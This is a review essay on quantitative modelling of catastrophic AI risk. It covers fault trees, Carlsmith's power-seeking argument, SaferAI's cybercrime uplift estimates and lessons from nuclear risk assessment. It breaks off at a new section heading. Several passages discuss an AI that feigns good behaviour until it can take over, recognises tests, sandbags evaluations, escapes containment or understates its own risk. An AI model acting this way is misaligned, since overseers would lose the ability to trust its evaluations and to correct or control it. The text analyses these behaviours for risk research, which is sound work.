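The diagram shows safeguards as boxes with arrows to the events they could influence. Boards that review risky research could affect whether anyone builds a seed AI. Confinement, which limits what an AI can reach, could affect whether it escapes. Technology that enhances human abilities could help people keep up with a soft takeoff but would be useless in a hard one. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow to each event because a safeguard may work better for some events than for others. For example, a review board might easily find a large project to imitate the brain, but might have little influence over an AI that emerged from the internet.

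Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, because they consider many of them highly uncertain. They are also unsure about some of the gates. They divide measures for making goals safe into those that developers build in before launch and those they use during takeoff, and label the gate between them "AND/OR?". The gate is an AND if either set of measures would be enough, since both must then fail for the goals to be unsafe, and an OR if safety needs both sets, since one failure is then enough. If each set independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 25% with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate. Better estimates of the two failure rates would not remove that difference.

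The containment branch has the same problem, though nobody has marked it with a question mark. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. Their next sentence describes an AI that takes off and escapes containment, which would be an AND gate. The AND reading makes more sense, since without takeoff there is no superintelligence to contain. Anyone putting numbers into the model needs to settle this first.

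### Where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the model to compare the views of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, and finds three disagreements that correspond to conditions in the tree.

Researchers disagree about whether people could recognise bad values in an AI that is still weaker than they are. Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn", in which the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks that a weak AI would give itself away, because lies quickly become hard to keep consistent. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". The answer affects containment, because people can contain an AI more easily if they notice the problem early.

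Bostrom thinks it is very hard to give an AI values that people would approve of, while Goertzel thinks it is only somewhat harder than teaching it other complex concepts. Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever values it has, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve its present goals. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, which might be acceptable to humans.

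Baum and colleagues turned these positions into probabilities. The numbers are their own, not Bostrom's or Goertzel's. The last column shows how much weight they put on Bostrom's view, with the rest going to Goertzel's:

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

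They set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience. Multiplying each column gives a 51% chance of catastrophe for Bostrom and 10% for Goertzel. For the combined estimate, they took a weighted average in each row and multiplied the results:

$$P = 0.51 \times 0.55 \times 0.905 \approx 0.25$$

Baum and colleagues say they made the estimates with little effort and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They think 25% is probably too high, partly because a seed AI may never be built. The calculation also treats the three questions as independent. With equal weights it gives 26%, but if whoever is right about one question is right about all of them, the result is the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%.

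The table also helps explain why Bostrom has proposed that scientists build superintelligence in strict isolation, while Goertzel wants the AI to learn from contact with many people. Baum and colleagues point out that isolation could make containment less likely to fail but could also make it harder for the AI to learn human values. On Bostrom's numbers, people already have a 90% chance of failing to give the AI safe goals. Isolation can raise that only to 100%, so it reduces the total risk as long as it cuts the chance of failed containment by more than a tenth. On Goertzel's numbers, the chance of failing to give the AI safe goals is 40% and could more than double, so isolation could easily do more harm than good. Both recommendations make sense given what each man believes, and a study of how well an isolated AI learns human values would help to choose between them.

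Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1, partly because AI in 2017 was nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. That reason is weaker now, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models have become better at telling tests from real use. But raising the weight to 0.5 lifts the combined estimate only from 25% to 27%, because the probabilities they assigned to Bostrom's and Goertzel's positions on containment were just ten percentage points apart.

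### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes the best-known argument of this type, which amounts to one path through an event tree. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Such a system may seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, including goals that its designers did not intend.

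Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, and the last column multiplies them as it goes:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
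| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every step. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave only the new total. Certainty that such systems would be possible by 2070 would have raised the product only to about 8% with the other steps unchanged, so he must have become more worried about a later step or about other routes to catastrophe.

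His reasons for the middle steps are more useful than the numbers. He gives the third step a probability of only 40%, partly because an AI needs a particular set of incentives to hide its intentions, and developers will be looking for this behaviour. Even if that step happens, he gives a 35% chance that the damage stays below $1 trillion, because he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings. He also stresses that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the permanent defeat of humanity.

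Carlsmith calls his estimates unstable. When he used low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

The result also depends heavily on how the top event is defined. In the last step, Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that losing control of the future would be an existential catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control is not in itself a catastrophe, so in their tree the AI must then do something terrible. The resulting percentages are not directly comparable because they are for different events.

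### From trees to maps of disagreement

A belief about AI often affects several parts of an argument. For instance, someone who expects sudden progress may doubt both that safety research will be ready in time and that small failures will give any warning. These doubts appear on separate branches of a tree, but a graph can show their shared source with arrows from that belief to both.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project drew a graph of this kind for the whole debate about catastrophic risk. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the "cruxes", the disagreements on which people's conclusions depend. The team reviewed the literature and consulted experts. Their map begins with general beliefs about AI and the analogies people use to reason about it. It then covers the ways of reaching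 high-level machine intelligence, whether progress will be gradual or sudden, and whether training will produce "mesa-optimizers", systems that have learned to pursue goals of their own. The final parts cover how safety research might affect these developments and how people could lose control. The team also built a software version in which users can enter their own probabilities and see what follows from them.

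Drawing such maps by hand is slow. Meyer (2025) uses language models to draw them in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a thesis that continues the project's approach. The software turns a text into a hierarchy of claims, then adds probabilities to make a Bayesian network. Meyer reports that it extracted Carlsmith's argument successfully and reduced weeks of work to minutes, though extraction is still imperfect and he has done only preliminary validation. Carlsmith also numbered his premises and gave each a probability, which makes his argument an easy test. Most writers on AI risk do neither, so much of a network built from their texts would be guesswork.

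These tools have not yet changed the field much. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk was still qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing their importance.

### How the shape of a tree biases the answer

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost any outcome look unlikely. If people hesitate to give any step a probability above 90%, the conclusion of a 6-step argument can reach at most 53%, and dividing the same argument into 12 steps lowers that limit to 28%. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the "multiple stage fallacy".

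When people estimate a later step, they may also fail to imagine that the earlier ones have happened. To estimate the fifth step in Carlsmith's argument, a reader has to picture a world where safe systems proved much harder to build, companies deployed dangerous ones anyway, and the damage has passed $1 trillion. Governments in that world have already failed to respond to several warnings. A reader who pictures today's governments instead will probably choose too low a number. If such errors affect the third, fourth and fifth steps, raising each by ten percentage points lifts the final probability from about 5% to 9%.

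The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system might seek power without having all the abilities Carlsmith lists. He therefore describes the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. This holds only if the six probabilities are right, and the product excludes other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people misusing an obedient system.

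Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps to check for these effects and again got about 5%. He had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the agreement is a weak test. He also warns that when fewer steps are used, people can overlook how many things have to happen for the answer to a single broad question to be yes.

OR gates, by contrast, raise the estimated probability of failure as more causes are added. Barrett and Baum list five ways in which an attempt to make an AI's goals safe could fail, including a mistake in the theory, a coding error and sabotage. Each could happen before or during takeoff, which makes ten ways to fail. An analyst who gave each of the ten an independent 5% chance would conclude that the attempt had a 40% chance of failing, perhaps without ever having thought 40% plausible.

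Vivid detail can also push estimates up. Touzet and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind because they are recent, emotional or widely publicised. Adding a detail to a story can lower its probability but never raise it, yet the detail may make the story easier to picture. Carlsmith has a related doubt about his own argument, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions are usually wrong. He adds that he discusses the subject mostly with people who already worry about it. There is no reason to expect the upward and downward biases to cancel out.

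### Loops and half-failures

Koessler and Schuett argue that fault trees and event trees may be too simple, on their own, to give much insight into catastrophic risks from AI. In these trees, as in a fishbone diagram, causes lead in one direction, and an event either happens or doesn't. Real catastrophes would involve technical, economic, political and social factors that affect one another. For example, two developers in a race may each cut safety testing because the other is doing so. A fault tree can't represent this, because neither decision comes first.

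Carlsmith's argument has the same difficulty. He describes how a serious failure could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements that would change how companies build the next systems, and how competition could undo those corrections. His calculation reduces all of this to two probabilities, 65% for major damage and 40% for total loss of power. Anyone who disagrees with the 40% has to go back to his text to find out whether he expects weak laws, fast progress or something else.

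Jackson and colleagues also point out that traditional methods assume analysts can specify most failures in advance, whereas large language models can fail in ways that hide the error. In a fault tree, hiding the error would connect the failure to the safeguard that should catch it, as with the manager who relies on the AI's stock report. Analysts could represent this connection if they knew about it, but they would often find out only after the failure.

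Koessler and Schuett accept that variations on fault trees may be very useful. A tree is probably adequate for parts of a problem with a fairly stable structure, such as the safeguards between a model and the internet. It is much less suited to a race between companies or a government's reaction.

### What a tree is good for if nobody believes the number

Most of the people who built these models defend them as aids to debate and understanding. Carlsmith mainly hopes to make debate more productive, and Baum and colleagues think the details of their analysis offer more insight than its numbers. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and 50% have little to discuss if they compare only those figures. If they fill in the same tree, they may find they agree about containment but disagree about whether an AI can learn human values, a question researchers can study.

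There is some evidence that the disagreements are the kind that fault trees can locate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what prominent optimists and pessimists about AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast, and concluded that they differ mainly in their forecasts and their ideas about causes, rather than in their moral values. But locating a disagreement doesn't resolve it. In an earlier project, opposing experts took part in months of structured discussion, and their views hardly converged.

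The defence also assumes that both sides accept the same tree. Carlsmith's argument describes a series of things that must all go wrong, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. Someone more pessimistic might start from the things that must all go right. If 20 developers each have a 97% chance of keeping control of their systems, and their chances are independent, there is only a 54% chance that all of them succeed. This person might accept most of Carlsmith's reasoning and still reject his total, and comparing their numbers step by step would not show why. It would help if each side drew its own tree before seeing the other's, because they could then see where the branches differ before arguing about percentages.

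## Estimating the probability and size of harm

Carlsmith chose all six probabilities himself, and his answer varied with his mood. SaferAI developed a more disciplined method that collects estimates from several specialists, ties them to tests of AI systems, and expresses the harm in dollars per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion study applies it to cybercrime.

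### Four numbers and six steps

For deliberate misuse of AI, the method multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{harm per year} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{harm per success}$$

Suppose 100 criminals each try to defraud a hospital twice a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If an AI system helps each criminal make three attempts a year and doubles the success rate to 10%, the expected harm rises to $30 million a year. The uplift, meaning the increase in risk that the AI causes, is $20 million a year. A test that only compared fraudulent emails written with and without AI might detect the higher success rate but not the extra attempts.

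Murray and colleagues reach figures like these in six steps, starting with the choice of scenarios. In cybercrime, their lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, and they keep a few that are plausible, have happened often and leave room for AI to help. This favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars. They accept this bias because they look only 12 months ahead, and new kinds of attack will probably make up a small share of the total in that time.

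Next they break each scenario into parameters to estimate. They split the attacker's probability of success into a probability for each stage of the attack. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match with tests. But if experts picture different versions of the same stage, their combined estimates may describe an attack that could never happen.

The third step is to estimate the same parameters for a baseline world where attackers get no real help from AI, using past attack rates, case studies and a specialist's review.

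In the fourth step, the team chooses indicators, which are measurements of AI systems relevant to the parameters. Uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI, would be good evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date when the next model appears. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run cheaply on a new system. They look for benchmarks that researchers respect, that resemble the stage in question and that the best systems cannot yet complete.

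The fifth step connects the indicators to the parameters. Experts imagine an AI system that can reliably do one benchmark task but usually fails at anything harder, and estimate how often attackers with access to that system would get through a given stage. After they do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, the team has a rough curve relating benchmark scores to the probability of getting through that stage. Anyone can then use the curve to estimate the probability for a new system from its score, without consulting the experts again. In the last step, a computer combines all the estimates into a range for annual harm.

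### From an expert's doubts to a range of outcomes

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists when data are scarce. In the Delphi technique, the best-known version, experts answer the same questions separately, see a summary of everyone's anonymous answers, and then revise their own. SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the material alone and writes down estimates with reasons. The group then discusses the points where they disagree most, and each expert makes a second, separate estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates. The experts don't have to agree, so a persuasive speaker can share a useful fact without forcing a consensus.

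For each parameter, the experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. An expert on hospital fraud might say that the success rate with AI is probably 10%, that it could be anywhere from 4% to 25%, and that she is 80% sure of that range. Murray and colleagues call this a three-point estimate. The experts give the extremes first to reduce overconfidence, because people who start with a single number tend to stay too close to it.

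Her answers describe a curve. Picture a hill drawn over a scale from 0% to 100%, with its peak at 10% and 80% of its area between 4% and 25%. The higher the hill at some value, the more plausible she finds that value. Murray and colleagues use a family of curves called Beta distributions, which can lean to either side but never go below 0% or above 100%. For quantities without a natural ceiling, such as the number of criminals, they use a related curve called PERT. If it runs from $a$ to $b$ and peaks at $m$, its mean is

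$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

A curve that runs from 50 to 300 criminals and peaks at the best guess of 100 has a mean of 125. The mean is higher than the best guess because the range extends further above 100 than below it. Someone who multiplied the best guesses would therefore underestimate the harm.

The computer combines the curves by Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces difficult algebra with many random draws. It picks one expert, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. After 100,000 rounds, it sorts the results. If 5,000 of them are above $80 million, there is an estimated 5% chance that the expected harm exceeds $80 million a year.

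That 5% expresses the experts' ignorance about the average year, not the chance of a disastrous one. Touzet and colleagues consider ignorance the main source of uncertainty about AI, so the choice is reasonable, but it leaves out how much losses vary around the average. An average loss of $1 million could come from 100 attacks that cost $1 million each, or from 99 that cost $100,000 and one that costs about $90 million. Experts asked for an average find it hard to allow for the $90 million attack. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate harm in such cases and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. Until someone does that, the output is closer to "probability times consequence" than to the curve that Kaplan and Garrick wanted.

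### Nine kinds of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. These range from amateurs tricking small firms into paying false invoices to a state stealing designs from a weapons maker. The study counts only economic losses, even for attacks on the power grid that could kill people.

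Their most fully documented scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and lock a company's data and demand payment. They estimate that without AI, ten groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs about $800,000. Multiplying these gives a loss of about $102 million a year.

As a check, they worked out what the criminals would earn. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all such criminals earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to one published estimate of $813 million for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the harm in this scenario, and the check does not cover the rest, which is the victims' cost of recovery. The underlying data are also poor. One security company puts the average ransom at about $550,000 and another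 at $3.9 million, though their figures cover somewhat different periods and victims.

The team used two benchmarks to estimate uplift. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The team also asked 43 cybersecurity experts to join the Delphi study, and nine agreed. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario alone, so the nine covered only that one. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

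In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected harm. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, who use deceptive messages to get into a victim's accounts. The estimates were higher still in every scenario for an AI system that could do all the tasks in both benchmarks. Systems have improved a good deal since October 2025, so these higher estimates are probably the better guide to current systems. Of the four numbers in the formula, the one that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never attempts per actor.

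The uncertainty is often larger than the uplift. The table shows three of the estimates for the ransomware scenario. Those with AI come from the language model, and the brackets give the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| Estimate | Without AI | With AI of October 2025 | With AI that completes both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
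| Chance of spreading through the victim's network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5 million) | $700,000 ($280,000–$1.8 million) | $760,000 ($380,000–$1.5 million) |

The most likely number of groups hardly changes with the AI of October 2025, but the upper end of the range is almost six times the baseline. The same row could be used to justify planning for either 12 groups or 58.

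### Where people and language models disagreed

Only the ransomware scenario has estimates from both human experts and the language model. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the model's figures for groups, attempts and damage were each half the experts', its estimate of the harm would be an eighth of theirs. The experts' estimate of the total increase was much larger than the model's, possibly by a factor of more than ten.

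The other eight scenarios depend on an estimator that gave lower answers than people did the only time anyone could compare them. Murray and colleagues accept that the totals may be too low. The totals may also be too high, because the study assumes that criminals get past every safeguard on the AI and that defenders do not respond with AI of their own.

In the two exceptional scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell when attackers used the AI of October 2025. The language model's stated rationale was that unreliable tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers, which is believable. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the apparent drop came from the shape of the model's estimates. Its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For example,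 if the PERT curve for the number of criminals ran from 75 to 125 instead of from 50 to 300, with its peak still at 100, the mean would fall from 125 to 100.

Some of the experts' answers were odd too. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, perhaps because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty. With nine experts, each contributes a ninth of the result, so a single misunderstanding can shift it noticeably. The language model sometimes estimated less harm from an AI that could do a harder task, although by definition that AI could also do all the easier ones.

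### One reviewer and three false numbers

SaferAI also tested whether expert review catches bad estimates. Murray and colleagues took a scenario with 12 probabilities, changed three of them, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave the result to a cybersecurity expert. They raised one probability from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and cut the third from 90% to 25%. The expert challenged all three, each time favouring a value closer to the original. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cybercrime.

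This is weak evidence. Murray and colleagues had warned the expert that the scenario might contain false values, which reviewers do not normally expect. Two of his three objections were mild: he called the first number "probably a little high" and the second "a little high, too". The paper does not report how he reacted to the nine genuine estimates, which matters because a reviewer who objected to all 12 would catch every false one. A reviewer who objected to six at random would still catch all three about one time in 11. The test also does not show that the original numbers were right, only that one specialist found them more believable than the altered ones. A better version would use several reviewers, give no warning, and count objections to genuine estimates as well as to false ones.

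### Estimates that rise and fall together

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop where 22 experts discussed problems that affect the whole field. One is that most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others. Modelling these links quickly becomes laborious as parameters are added, because 5 parameters have 10 pairs that might be related, and 10 parameters have 45.

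In the hospital fraud example, a link between two uncertain quantities raises the chance of the worst case much more than it raises the expected harm. Suppose criminals with AI will make either two or four attempts each, and either 5% or 15% of the attempts will succeed, with both values of each quantity equally likely. If the two quantities are independent, the expected harm is $30 million, and there is a 25% chance of the worst case, $60 million. If a capable AI raises both numbers and a weak one raises neither, the expected harm is $35 million, and the chance of the worst case doubles to 50%.

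SaferAI's method deals with some of this. Each round of the simulation uses a single expert's estimates, so a pessimist's numbers stay together, and several parameters depend on the same benchmark score. But the method omits other links. For example, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a crime with a higher success rate would probably attract more criminals, which their calculation leaves out. Adding every such link would not necessarily help, because someone would have to estimate the strength of each, and Jackson and colleagues warn that these new guesses could add more uncertainty than they remove.

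### Weak tests and missing outcomes

Workshop participants also worried about benchmarks. They can show that an ability exists, but they are a poor measure of how often people would use it or how much damage would follow. Developers can also train a system to do well on them.

In the cybercrime study, no benchmark fitted the stage in which criminals negotiate a ransom, so the team used Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a criminal could lock the data. Neither of the study's two benchmarks tests the ability to deceive people, yet the study found the largest uplift in phishing, which depends on deception. That finding may well be right, since language models write persuasive emails, but it came from the language model's general knowledge about crime, and the benchmark scores contributed very little.

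Validating AI risk models is harder still, because the catastrophes they cover have not happened. People who model floods, by contrast, can compare their predictions with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show that an AI risk model is valid without seeing the outcomes it exists to prevent. The baseline of attacks made without AI is also becoming harder to measure, because these attacks become rarer as more criminals use AI.

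Analysts can partly check a model by varying each parameter to see whether the conclusion changes, which shows where better evidence would help most. They can also run an uplift study on a single stage and compare the result with the experts' prediction. Murray and colleagues hope to register such predictions in advance so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. One of their ransomware models predicts that attacks per group will rise enough for security companies to notice once AI systems can complete every task in BountyBench. If no rise appears, the model is wrong somewhere, but the error may be hard to find because attackers, defenders and AI systems are all changing at once.

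### A network built around a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network for estimating the probability that an AI system has crossed a risk threshold, a level of risk that somebody has judged intolerable. The network is meant to show how abilities, attackers and defences together determine whether the threshold is crossed. The paper illustrates the approach with phishing. SaferAI also arranges its estimates in Bayesian networks, but each of its networks follows one attack through its stages.

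A network of this kind can take in new evidence. Suppose the threshold for hospital fraud is $20 million a year. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new AI system is good at deceiving hospital staff. If it is, they put the chance of crossing the threshold at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. Then the system succeeds in a trial with volunteers, which a good deceiver would do 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a good deceiver becomes

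$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

The chance of crossing the threshold rises to about 35%. If the hospital then trains its staff to recognise deception, the analysts can add the training as another node and lower the 50% accordingly.

An ordinary Bayesian network cannot represent feedback, because its arrows cannot form a loop. For example, if hospitals train their staff to spot fake emails, criminals may switch to phone calls, and the hospitals will then change the training. Analysts can represent this by copying the network for each month and drawing arrows from one month to the next, but every copy adds more numbers to estimate.

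The tables inside the network also grow fast, because each node needs a probability for every combination of its causes. With 3 yes-or-no causes there are 8 combinations, with 10 there are 1,024, and with 20 there are more than a million. No panel of experts could fill in the largest table, so analysts have to leave out causes or assume a simple rule for how the causes combine. In practice the network will be small, and its estimate will depend on what the analysts left out.

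### Why loss of control is harder

Murray and colleagues believe their method would also suit loss-of-control scenarios, because these have an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. They have not tested it in depth on such scenarios, and at least two of the things it relies on would be missing.

One difficulty in estimating the probability of losing control of an advanced AI system is the lack of a baseline. People committed fraud long before they had AI, so an expert can say that AI will double the success rate. Loss of control can't happen without advanced AI, so its baseline is zero, and doubling zero gives zero. With no historical rate to start from, experts would have to supply the whole probability from their imagination. They would also have no agreed list of stages to work from. The cybercrime study took its stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do,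 and Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent exists for loss of control.

The other difficulty is that the system may distort the evidence used to estimate the risk. Suppose analysts put the chance that an AI would resist its controllers at 10%, and they have a test that catches 80% of such systems and never flags a safe one. If the AI passes, the probability falls to about 2%. But if a dangerous AI can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, it will pass as reliably as a safe one. The probability then stays at 10%, however many times the analysts repeat the test. To interpret a pass, they would need to know whether the AI can recognise the test.

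Specialists use the term sandbagging for an AI deliberately performing badly on tests of its abilities. Sandbagging would make every estimate that depends on those tests too low at the same time. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of sandbagging would outweigh every other parameter if analysts included it in their networks.

Using language models as experts makes the problem worse. People at the workshop worried that asking AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI is circular. For ransomware, the concern is mainly that the estimates may repeat errors in the training data. For loss of control, a misaligned model could have a reason to give a low estimate. A developer should therefore not use a model's own estimate as the probability that it will escape.

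### Whether to publish the numbers

Murray and colleagues advise people not to use their exact figures for decisions, but they published them to give critics something to correct. An expert who doubts that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware has little specific to dispute. If the estimate is that each group makes 200 attacks a year, she can say that the figure should be 50 and explain why. Modellers can also learn if a prediction, such as a tenfold rise in losses, turns out to be wrong. As Touzet and colleagues argue, scenarios without estimates cannot help anyone weigh one risk against another.

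People tend to remember an estimate but forget its range. Many experts at the workshop doubted that detailed models were worth building on the poor data available, because the detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Published figures may also influence the next group of experts, who will then appear to confirm them. Because some scenarios contain information that could help an attacker, Jackson and colleagues suggest releasing the general findings widely and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies, although this would make the work harder for outsiders to check.

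The most serious danger is that someone will treat a low total as proof of safety. Each model covers only some of the ways harm could happen, so many experts at the workshop regarded the results as lower bounds. A system is too dangerous if its lower bound is above the limit a government has set, but it may still be too dangerous if the bound is below the limit, because the missing scenarios could make up the difference. A developer that publishes a low total should therefore have to say which scenarios it left out.

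Publishing estimates seems justified when they include their ranges and assumptions and people use them mainly to compare safeguards. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do, and checking whether they rank the possible safeguards in the same order. Such rankings can hold even when the estimate of harm is far off. In SaferAI's formula, a safeguard that halves the success rate halves the harm, whether the harm was $10 million or $100 million, so it beats one that cuts the number of attempts by a quarter. But if the better safeguard costs $8 million a year, that is more than the harm it prevents in the first case and far less in the second, so deciding whether to buy it still requires a rough estimate of the harm.

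## How nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants assess risk

Nuclear regulators have also had to decide whether to trust a total estimate of risk or use it only for comparisons, and they settled the question after a public dispute. Several of the methods described so far come from the nuclear industry. These methods keep a reactor safe only if somebody demands the assessment, checks it and acts on the findings. In nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry, regulations determine who does this.

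### A meltdown estimate without a meltdown

In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission, met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to discuss estimating the risk of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures and add them up. Hanauer agreed, but the society quotes him as asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

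The work took three years and involved 60 people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over regulating reactors, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). By then, commercial reactors of the types it covered had together run for some 200 years, and none had melted its fuel. Rasmussen's team still estimated the probability of a core melt, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980.

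The team calculated this figure from smaller events that engineers could count. It combined event trees with fault trees that used data on pumps, pipes, valves and human error. A reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, so the team could concentrate on sequences of events that led to melting. To estimate deaths, the team worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and population.

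The executive summary estimated that 100 reactors had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people or more, the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many in an American population centre. The comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. The team also estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which could total several thousand.

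### What the reviewers rejected and what they kept

In 1977 the NRC asked a panel of seven, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. But they were certain that its margin of error, given as a factor of five in either direction, was "greatly understated".

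Some of the study's assumptions made reactors look too dangerous. For example, it did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Other flaws made reactors look too safe, such as inadequate treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Lewis and colleagues also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study had concluded.

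They nevertheless called the method sound and urged the NRC to adopt it faster. Where data were scarce, they recommended using it to map how accidents could unfold, "without pressure to quantify" what nobody could quantify. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that the method could give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

The NRC accepted the criticism. In January 1979, its chairman sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still allowed its staff to use the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents if the data were good enough.

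Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a valve that had stuck open. Its operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted, destroying the reactor. Rasmussen's team had named small losses of coolant and operator error as important causes of meltdowns when most engineers worried about large pipe breaks. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in a short NRC history also titled *The Reactor Safety Study* that the accident saved the report.

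Wellock traces the study's troubles to the Atomic Energy Commission's role in promoting nuclear power, because some of its officials wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. A developer that estimates the risk of its own AI has a similar interest in finding that the risk is low.

### Safety goals and the accident record

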